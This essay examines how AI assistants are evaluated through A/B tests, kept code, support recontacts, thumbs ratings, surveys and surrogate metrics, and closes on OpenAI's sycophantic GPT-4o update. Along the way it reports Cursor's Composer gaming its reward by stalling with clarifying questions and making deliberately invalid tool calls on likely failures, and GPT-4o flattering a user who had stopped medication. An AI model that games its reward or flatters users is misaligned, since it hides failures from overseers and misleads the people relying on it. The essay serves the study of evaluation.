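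The other results concern Composer, Cursor's own coding model, which the company trains partly on users' responses to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that agent edits persisted 2.28% more often after an update to version 1.5, while dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Neither post gives the number of users or a margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gains are. In both cases, though, kept code and follow-ups moved in the expected directions, which lends the results some support because the two measures come from different sources, the project and the chat.

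Kept code is a flawed measure of task success. A programmer may abandon a project and leave all the code in place, or delete a good function because the customer changed their mind. Random assignment spreads such cases evenly between the groups, so they mostly add noise. But it does not correct for a version of the assistant that raises its Keep Rate by attempting less.

Composer did something close to this during training. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Earlier, Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely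 to fail, which removed those failures from the calculation.

An A/B test can reward the same behaviour without any training on the metric. Suppose each version receives 100 requests to change some code:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests that led to an edit | 90 | 60 |
| Edits kept | 72 | 54 |
| Keep rate | 80% | 90% |
| Kept edits per request | 0.72 | 0.54 |

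The new version has a higher keep rate but leaves 18 more people without a lasting edit. Some of its questions may have been sensible, but the team should at least see the last row before it decides. Showing fewer edit suggestions was an improvement at GitHub, but nobody had requested those suggestions, so withholding a poor one left no request unmet.

Cursor also has a language model read the user's reply to the agent's first attempt. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting an error report as a reliable sign of failure. These measures can justify dropping a change as well as shipping one. When Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions, quality barely changed, and the company decided the difference was not worth the cost.

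### Support tickets and silence

Customer service companies can also check later whether a problem was solved, because a person with an unsolved problem often returns. The software company Intercom sells an AI support agent called Fin and charges for each conversation Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when the customer leaves without asking for more help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". This treats all abandonment as good abandonment, even though customers commonly give up on chatbots.

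A conversation can count as resolved by Fin even if a member of staff replies after Fin does. Intercom had earlier said that such a conversation would not count, but it corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its user forum.

In May 2026, an Intercom customer asked for a stricter check: how many people open a new conversation within a chosen period after Fin has supposedly solved their problem (Osmundsen, 2026, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*). He pointed out that even someone who confirms an answer may later find that it did not work. Intercom marked the request as released the following month.

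Counting the customers who return can reverse a decision. Suppose each version handles 1,000 customers. The current version resolves 600 cases, but 60 of those customers return within two weeks, which leaves 540. The new version resolves 660, but 150 return, which leaves 510. The new version is 10% better on resolutions alone but about 6% worse once returns are subtracted.

Some of those returns will concern unrelated problems, but random assignment makes these about equally common in both groups. Returns through another channel are harder to deal with. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) notes that Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer reopens it, but misses someone who emails or phones three days later. A new version that leads people to phone would look like a success unless the company can match its call records to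 its chats.

### Tasks that leave no trace

Task success is hard to read from behaviour when someone asks for personal advice, such as whether to move back in with an ex-husband or how to tell a brother that he drinks too much. There is no file change or reopened ticket to indicate whether the advice helped. The conversation with the brother may not happen until Christmas, and it may go badly even though the advice was good. Much of education has the same problem, because a student can finish an assignment with an assistant's help without learning how to do the next one.

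When evidence of success is missing, a language model can be used to judge success from the transcript. In a report on about a million conversations from November 2025, Anthropic had Claude assess whether it had completed what the user asked. Claude rated 78% of requests for help with personal life management as successful, against 61% for software development. Anthropic observes that harder tasks tend to have lower success rates. The gap may also arise because failed code often produces an error message that the user brings back to the chat, while a failed meal plan does not. If so, Claude would overrate success most on tasks where the transcript contains the least evidence of failure.

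Anthropic checked its measures against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts and claims only that they are directionally accurate. That may be enough to describe broad patterns of use. An A/B test needs a more reliable judge, because a new version could score higher just by sounding more as if it had finished the task.

Other teams judge quality before the test and measure user behaviour during it. Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's shopping sites, have an assistant that answers questions about photographs. In *SkillChain*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the assistant's answers to 1,000 stored queries. In the A/B test that followed, they measured how many people interacted with the assistant, how often people read answers in full, how long they stayed and whether they returned. The improvements in these metrics are compatible with better shopping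 advice, but none of the metrics shows whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

A general assistant handles all of these tasks, and a single average of measured success will mostly describe those whose success shows in user behaviour. Suppose a fifth of conversations are about code and the team can measure success only in those. A new version that writes better code but gives worse advice about divorce would raise the average. Reporting results separately for each kind of task, along with the share of conversations in which success could be measured, would at least show which tasks the average leaves out.

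## What do thumbs, comparisons and surveys tell?

Companies can ask users what they think of an assistant's answers. Many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some occasionally show two answers and let the user choose, and a company can also send a survey at the end of a session or weeks later. These methods all produce satisfaction ratings, meaning users' stated opinions. They can cover tasks whose outcomes don't appear in the logs, such as deciding whether to move back in with an ex-husband. But they only cover people who choose to respond, and those people can only judge what they know at the time.

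### Thumbs on a single answer

Users rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. A random sample of 372 regular users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations had at least one rating. The researchers think this is because people have little reason to interrupt their work to rate a response.

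Thumbs are a slow way to compare two versions because users rate so few answers. When about half of ratings are positive, a test needs roughly 40,000 ratings in each group to reliably detect a change of one percentage point. With only 0.6% of answers rated, each group needs nearly 7 million answers to collect that many ratings.

Unhappy users are also more likely than happy ones to say how they feel. When Nam and colleagues had a language model read what the developers typed next, it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found a similar imbalance in public ChatGPT logs, where users voiced dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Users have more reason to complain than to say thanks, because a complaint can get them a better answer. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that people who have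 what they came for may leave without comment, which is another case of good abandonment.

Google got about 13 times as many signals from users' replies as from the thumbs buttons. A model labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. Developers whose messages were more negative in one month were slightly less likely to return the next month (a correlation of 0.15).

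Someone who has just read an answer can judge whether it is clear, polite and on topic, but often not whether it is correct. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. The buttons also record no reason, so a thumbs down for a wrong date looks the same as one for a rude tone. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes such feedback as noisy, sparse and skewed towards coarse accept-or-reject judgments.

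### When the raters change

Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, and users rate 1% of the answers that satisfy them and 4% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 answers, the 8,000 that satisfy get 80 thumbs up and the other 2,000 get 80 thumbs down, so the dashboard shows 50% approval.

In general, if q is the true share of satisfied users, a the share of them who rate and b the share of dissatisfied users who rate, then

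thumbs-up share = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

An A/B test can tolerate this bias if a and b are the same in both groups. If true satisfaction rises from 80% to 82%, the thumbs-up share rises from 50% to about 53%, which at least is the right direction. The trouble starts when the new version changes who rates. Suppose it ends its successful answers with a cheerful line asking for a thumbs up, and satisfied users become twice as likely to give one:

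| Per 10,000 answers | Current version | New version, equally good | New version, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 160 | 150 |
| Thumbs down | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Thumbs-up share | 50% | 67% | 60% |

In the last column, satisfaction has fallen by five points while the metric has risen by ten. As with messages per active user, random assignment does not prevent this, because people in different arms see different answers before they decide whether to rate.

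Counting thumbs up and thumbs down separately, per 10,000 answers, makes the problem easier to spot. If users still rated 1% of answers, even a version that satisfied everyone would collect only 100 thumbs up, so better answers alone cannot explain 160. A jump in the total number of ratings is also a warning sign.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) sort conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of ratings. This keeps a small topic with many angry users from dominating the average. They tested several versions on simulated feedback, with GPT-4 scores as a proxy for true quality. The plain average of the thumbs was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their best method was wrong by 4 to 13.

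That method needed outside information about how often each kind of feedback arrives. The versions without it missed by 22 to 33 points, because the same counts fit many combinations of q, a and b. An approval rate of 50% could mean 80% satisfaction with the response rates above, or 50% satisfaction with equal response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment where quality was 34% according to ratings and 83% after correction, but that example comes from an earlier publication of their own method. To estimate a and b, a team would do better to survey a random sample of the people who did not rate.

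### A choice between two answers

In a side-by-side comparison, one person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This removes the effect of differences in how generous people are, since even someone who never gives a thumbs up can have a preference. It can also expose mistakes, because a reader who sees two different dates for the Battle of Lepanto knows that at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it won't reveal the error if both answers give the same wrong date.

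People who compare answers may not want the same things as ordinary users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that shows answers from two anonymous models, come to evaluate the models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), their conversations are shorter and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those of people who used a free version of ChatGPT's models for everyday work. A company that asks its own users to compare answers gets more typical requests, but users in a hurry may skip the comparison or pick the answer that finished first.

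*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta collected annotators' choices for its reward models and filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the models would not learn to favour those features. Paid annotators respond to every pair, which avoids selective response, but they are judging answers that somebody else needed.

Comparisons count wins without measuring their size. Suppose a new version phrases things slightly better in 60 of 100 conversations and gives a dangerously wrong dose of medicine in the other 40. If every reader picks the better reply, the new version still wins 60% to 40%. A comparison also usually covers a single reply. The user then continues with only one of the answers, so the vote can't show which version would have been better over twenty messages.

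### Surveys and the people who ignore them

A survey can cover a whole session or a month of use. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for conversational systems, asked people for a rating when the conversation ended. By then, a user knows whether the assistant dealt with everything they raised, though not whether the advice will work. A survey at the end can miss users who give up halfway and close the app before the question appears.

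Response rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers in early 2026. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it paid about 70% of all participants an average of $200 (METR, 2026). *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had agreed to send feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 responses for 111 conversations (86.5%).

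The response rate limits what you can conclude from a survey without further assumptions. Suppose 70% of respondents say they got what they needed. If 86.5% of the people invited respond, the figure for everyone invited is between 61% and 74%, whatever the rest would have said. If 2% respond, it could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

In an A/B test, the team can invite users to take the survey at random, at the same rate in both groups, and compare how many respond. If the new version gets clearly more or fewer responses, average scores may differ because different kinds of users responded. Similar response rates are reassuring but do not prove that similar people responded.

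### The developers who felt faster

Even honest people who know their work well can misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

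The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The programmers reported the time for each task themselves and usually recorded their screens, so losing track of time doesn't fully explain their mistake. They could observe how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it, and random assignment provided that comparison.

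Users in an A/B test have the same difficulty, because none of them can compare the two versions over the same week. Users who are asked "Has the assistant become more helpful?" have to guess at the comparison. It is better to ask both groups a question about what happened, such as "Did you finish the task?", and compare the groups' answers.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and is not a current estimate. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second study, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

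METR considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of any speedup, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than in its first study. The second study does not show whether developers still overestimate that help, so the gap of about 40 points is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, but a team can't correct them by subtracting it.

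### What the question asks

Changing a survey question can affect the result as much as changing the product. METR's 2026 survey asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had increased the speed of their work, and how much its value. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher, because AI lets people quickly do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project does not need.

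The wording mattered even among the questions about value. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the two questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

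For an assistant, "did you like this?" and "did you get what you needed?" measure different things, and each changes meaning with time:

| Question | Asked straight away | Asked after the user has acted |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you like this answer?" | Tone, clarity and whether it looks right | A memory of the answer, coloured by what happened next |
| "Did you get what you needed?" | A prediction that the answer will work | Whether it worked, including luck and the user's own effort |

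A user who asks how to fix a dripping tap can rate the advice within seconds, but until they try the repair, they can only predict whether it will work. They will be more optimistic if the assistant sounds very sure of itself. An immediate rating can therefore rise because the advice is better or because the user has become overconfident.

### Ratings after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the effect of delaying feedback until after the outcome is known. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot from the same language model, using another model to play the customer and choose between conversations. The simulated customer chose right after the conversation for one version, and after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase for the other, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer required.

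Then 200 people tried the chatbots, 100 with each. Each received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot about products whose features they could not see, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

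| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by 0.05, about a third of the standard error, so a team that stopped there would have called the result a tie. The ratings after the outcome differed by 1.06, more than five standard errors. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating had no significant correlation with how well the purchase served the customer.

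Participants in the experiment were not spending their own money on a television, and hindsight was unusually easy to get because they learned the truth within the same session. Real users may wait months for an outcome or never discover that the advice was wrong.

Ratings from real conversations suggest that the same problem occurs outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for cases where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or making moral judgments and personal decisions for them. Users gave the conversations with such a risk a thumbs up more often than average. The approval rate was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, but above average when a user had come to believe something false, apparently without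 realising it.

The study compares different conversations, not different answers to the same request, so it cannot show that those users would have rated a more careful answer lower. But as in the shopping experiment, approval fell when people found out what had gone wrong. The study also shows that delayed ratings do not help if the user never finds out.

A delayed survey should ask about one particular request, because after three weeks a regular user may have forgotten which answer helped. The team could pick a conversation at random and ask, "Did the repair to your tap work?" The delay should suit the task, perhaps a day for a recipe and a month for a job application. Fewer people will respond to a delayed survey than to one sent the same day, and those who had bad results may be the most likely to respond. If the team also asks the same people for a rating on the day, it can compare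 how far ratings fall under each version. A steeper fall under the new version would suggest that its answers raise expectations more than they help.

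## Can a one-week test stand in for long-run value?

Even a survey sent a month after the request comes too late for most A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from 13 organisations that most experiments last two weeks or less. The paper records what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on in a day of discussion. They all said that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year but cannot feasibly wait that long for each test.

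Teams therefore use a proxy metric, something they can measure now in place of a goal that is slow or hard to measure. A good proxy has to do more than predict which users will stay. People who send many messages in their first week are probably more likely to be using the assistant a year later, partly because they have more free time or more work that suits it. But a version that gets the same people to send more messages won't necessarily keep them longer.

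### Predicting the outcome from early measures

Medical researchers have long used early signs such as tumour size to judge treatments whose real aim is survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several early measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

The team starts with older records of users whose long-run outcome it already knows. It fits a model that predicts the outcome, Y, from the early measures, S, and from facts that predate the test, X, such as the user's country. The surrogate index is the average outcome for people with those early measures and that background:

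index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The team then runs a short A/B test, computes the index for every user in it and compares the two groups. If W is 1 for the new version and 0 for the current one,

estimated long-run effect = E[index | W = 1] − E[index | W = 0].

With a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each early measure by its coefficient and adding up the results. Suppose old records show that the chance of being active in month six is

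0.20 + 0.05 × (days active in week one) + 0.10 × (1 if the user tried a second kind of task).

In a one-week test, the new version raises days active by 0.10 on average and the share of people who try a second kind of task by 2 percentage points. The predicted gain in month six is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in four parts of California. They hid Riverside's long-run results and used the other three areas to learn the link between early and late outcomes. Their estimate from six quarters of data was close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The index is more precise because it leaves out changes in later employment that can't be predicted from the early measures. Sigerson and colleagues warn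 that this precision can mislead, because the smaller standard error accounts only for chance and not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

### The assumption that can fail

The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the version affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures. In symbols,

W ⊥ Y | S, X,

which means that W and Y are independent once S and X are known. If two people have the same background and the same first week, knowing which version each of them used should not help anyone predict which will still be around in month six.

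Now suppose the new version in the example won its extra activity by sounding very sure of itself. People enjoy the first week. By month three, some of them have acted on bad advice and stopped trusting the assistant. Among people whose first weeks looked identical, those on the new version are 1.5 percentage points less likely to be active in month six. The true effect is then

0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 points,

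but the index still predicts a gain of 0.7. It uses nothing except first-week measures and background, so it has no way to register a loss that begins later.

A second assumption, comparability, is that early measures predict the outcome in the test just as they did in the old records. Athey and colleagues give an advertising example in which this fails. If the old records come from informative advertisements, people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement will raise clicks without raising purchases, so an index built on clicks alone will overestimate its effect on purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index reduces the error. A team testing an assistant could also add a measure of whether people bring the assistant more important tasks, though that will help only if trust starts to fall during the test.

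Checking whether surrogacy holds requires at least one long experiment, because neither the old records nor the short test contains all three of the version, the early measures and the long-run outcome for the same people. Some error is also likely every time, because a new version goes on answering questions after the test ends, and a bad answer in week ten can drive someone away without having affected anything in week one. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent change violates the classical assumption for this reason. A team needs to know how large the error is and whether it is ever large enough to reverse a decision.

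### How often an early gain becomes a loss

The workshop's participants mostly thought that reversals were rare. Microsoft's experimenters had reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But the participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to how a ranking system treats the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues collect several examples of the last kind:

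| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from a random group's ranking | After a month, more activity on most metrics | After two years, less activity overall |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | After a year, more time spent |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time up |
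| Bing deliberately made its results less relevant | More effort spent refining queries | Fewer return visits |

A team that relied on a one-week test of activity would have chosen the wrong version in the first three cases, and probably in the fourth if it counted queries. These cases matter for assistants because a new model version mainly changes the quality of content. The general rule that effects rarely change sign comes mostly from other kinds of change, so it offers less reassurance about a new model version than about a new menu.

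The record of long experiments is also incomplete, because companies end tests early when a version looks clearly bad and reserve long tests for their biggest changes. Sigerson and colleagues say there is still little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. A badge that Pinterest tested raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Effects can also grow. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, as effects did in Google's advertising experiments, about 15% of it is visible after one week (1 − 2^(−7/30)) and 28% after two. A one- or two-week test sized to detect the full effect would therefore usually miss it.

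### How Google measured what users learn

Google's search advertising team faced this problem. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore all ads, which Google calls ads blindness.

Running the test for longer did not measure the learned effect of extra advertisements well. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect is much larger than the learned one and drifts with the season and with other changes to the system. Small drifts can hide what users have learned, and they found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with a model.

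After the two groups had used different versions for months, both received the same version for a while. Any remaining difference between them had to come from their earlier experience. This gave reliable measurements, but only after the test had ended.

To follow the learning as it happened, Google also gave the new version each day to a fresh random set of browsers that had almost always seen the old one. It compared these with browsers that had been on the new version since the start. Both groups saw the same page that day and differed only in their history, so a gap in how often they clicked on ads measured what the long-exposed users had learned.

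From these studies, Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the long-run effect from measures available in a short test (*Focus on the Long-Term*, 2015). Users learned from the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. Google used such models to build an OEC that accounts for long-run effects, and it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

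Google's method produced few data points because each was a study that usually lasted about three months. The model handled changes in ad quality but not changes to page design, which were much harder to predict.

An assistant's makers could copy the experiment more easily than the model. They could give two groups different versions for three months, then switch both groups to the same version and see whether the people who had used the more flattering one now ask fewer questions or check answers more often than the other group. If the assistant stores memories of its users, it would still respond differently to the two groups, which would complicate the comparison.

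### Netflix's check on 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how well short-term results predict longer-term results, using 1,098 new versions from 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. For each version, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual average.

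The two readings led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because 79% of the versions had no significant effect at two months, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the index showed no significant effect for 86.5% of versions. The gap between 79% and 86.5% means the two readings disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions, so they could have agreed on at most 92.5%.

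The index identified 65% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month reading. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant gain at two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running tests faster makes up for the missed launches. If two-week tests find 65% of the good versions that two-month tests would, a company needs about 54% more tests to find as many (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and switching to two-week tests could let it run up to 300% more. The argument depends on the company having enough good ideas to use the extra tests.

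The 14-day and 63-day results agree partly because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Two months may also be too early to see a loss of trust. In the Facebook experiment without quality signals, activity was still higher after one month, and the published results report its decline only at the two-year mark.

Workshop participants found that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to improve on as a proxy. Some targets, such as three-month retention, have no obvious short-run version. Early readings of the target can also be a poor basis for decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested rules for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a rule that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not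 detectably beat the existing rule.

### Learning the weights from past tests

A team with several early metrics needs to decide how much weight to give each one in its OEC. It could choose the weights by reasoning. If it has also measured the long-run outcome in enough past tests, it can instead learn the weights from which early changes went with long-run gains.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, judge a proxy by how well its measured effect in a new test would correlate with the true long-run effect. For a single metric,

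proxy quality = r / √(1 + e).

Here r is the correlation, across tests, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-run goal, and e is the variance of the measurement noise divided by the variance of the true effects on the proxy. A metric can therefore be a bad proxy because its true effects correlate poorly with those on the long-run goal or because its measurements are too noisy. Larger tests reduce the noise but don't improve the correlation.

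Consider a team with two metrics. Messages per person are easy to measure precisely but only loosely related to long-run retention. Second-week return is closely related to it but noisy. The team expresses each effect in units of that metric's typical true effect. If the two metrics' true effects are unrelated to each other, and so is their noise, the best weights are proportional to r / (1 + e):

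| | Messages per person | Second-week return |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with long-run effect (r) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Relative noise (e), 100,000 users | 0.5 | 6 |
| Weight, 100,000 users | 64% | 36% |
| Relative noise (e), 1 million users | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Weight, 1 million users | 36% | 64% |

Suppose a new version raises messages by one unit and lowers second-week return by one unit. The combined score is about +0.3 in the small test and −0.3 in the large one. The same measured results lead to opposite decisions because, in the small test, a one-unit fall in second-week return could easily be chance. When two metrics overlap, the full method also avoids giving both a high weight.

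The correlation r is hard to estimate. If a treatment group happens to contain a larger share of keen users, its message count and long-run retention will both look too high, so the two measured effects will be correlated even if the treatment has no effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that strong relationships appear even when researchers reshuffle users into groups at random. One remedy is to split each test's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead estimate the noise within each test and use a statistical model to separate it from the true effects.

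They tried their method on 307 past tests of a large recommendation system, checking the weights on tests not used to learn them. The learned combination had a proxy quality of 0.302, against 0.279 for an earlier way of choosing weights and 0.258 for the best single metric. A correlation of 0.3 is still weak, even though these tests had roughly a million to a hundred million users each.

Netflix has put a learned metric into use. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company built a weighted composite metric from past tests and compared it with its existing decision metric on 123 tests similar to the ones it planned to run. The new metric did better, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests.

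Few makers of assistants are likely to have such a history. A team needs at least as many long experiments as it has metrics to weight, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few relevant ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that new tests resemble old ones, but weights learned from changes to a chat window may not apply to a new model.

Using the weights can also make them wrong. One workshop participant described a team that finds day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity, then starts sending a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity but remove the reason it predicted loyalty.

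### Meta's forecast from six-hour returns

Meta has tried to predict the result of an assistant's A/B test before any user sees the new version. The evaluator in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* begins with a classifier trained on logged conversations. The classifier uses a conversation and the assistant's reply to predict whether the user will start another session within six hours of the current one ending.

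Each candidate version answers 4,832 stored prompts, and the classifier scores the answers. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then converts the difference between the candidate's average score and the control's into a predicted change in engagement. The formula also uses three other facts about the two versions, including whether the candidate is in a higher or lower capability tier than the control. Meta compared the predictions with engagement over seven days in real tests.

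The study covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, some of which Meta used to develop the method. The fairest test is the 113 comparisons from experiments that ran after Meta had fixed the formula. On these, the evaluator had an F1 score of 81.1%, while the classifier's raw score had an F1 of only 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

Most of that improvement came from knowing each model's tier. All 31 of the raw score's wrong calls were among the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers. In an earlier batch, it got the direction wrong in all 22 such comparisons, and the tier term corrected them. For the 78 comparisons between models of the same tier, the full evaluator scored 66.7% and the raw classifier 63.0%, a difference that could be chance. But Meta mainly uses the evaluator to compare training checkpoints and system prompts (the standing instructions a model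 receives), and those comparisons are mostly within one tier.

Meta computed each prediction before the corresponding experiment, so the predictions could not have been fitted to the results. But its researchers did not fix the analysis in advance, and they chose to split the results by tier after they knew the outcomes. The predictions are on a three-day scale while the outcomes cover seven days, so the study supports claims about the direction of an effect but not its size.

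A surrogate index would connect the first week to a later outcome. Meta's evaluator covers only the first week, and it predicts engagement rather than benefit. According to the study, engagement "is not user welfare", and a return within six hours does not distinguish a person who found the assistant useful from one who did not. For example, someone who returns at three because their code failed at noon counts the same as someone who returns with a new project.

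### Which versions need a longer test

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but that even a few are worth having. After selected releases, a company could keep a small random group on the old version for several months to check the predictions it made from its one-week tests. If it keeps updating the assistant for everyone else, the experiment measures the combined effect of all the updates instead of the effect of one release.

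A longer test also reaches people a short one misses. A daily user will appear in a one-week test, but most people who open the assistant once a month will not. The one-week result therefore mostly reflects heavy users, who may react differently to a new version than occasional users do.

Long tests delay improvements for some users and require engineers to maintain an old model. The cases in which early and late results disagreed suggest which changes justify a long test. A warmer, more confident or more agreeable version could please people in week one, perhaps more than any other version, and disappoint them in month six, which is unlikely with a faster server or a clearer menu.

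## How did a test favour a flattering version of GPT-4o?

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o partly because it had done well in an A/B test. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a reported exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

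OpenAI gave its first explanation in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one in a post-mortem on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

### A new reward for pleasing users

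OpenAI updates GPT-4o by repeating the last stage of its training. The model first learns from examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

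The April update combined changes to memory, to how feedback was used and to how fresh the training data was. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are

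frank reply = 0.8 − 0.4w, flattering reply = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The frank reply wins as long as w is below 0.375. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead. Both together raise w to 0.4, so training starts to favour the flattering reply.

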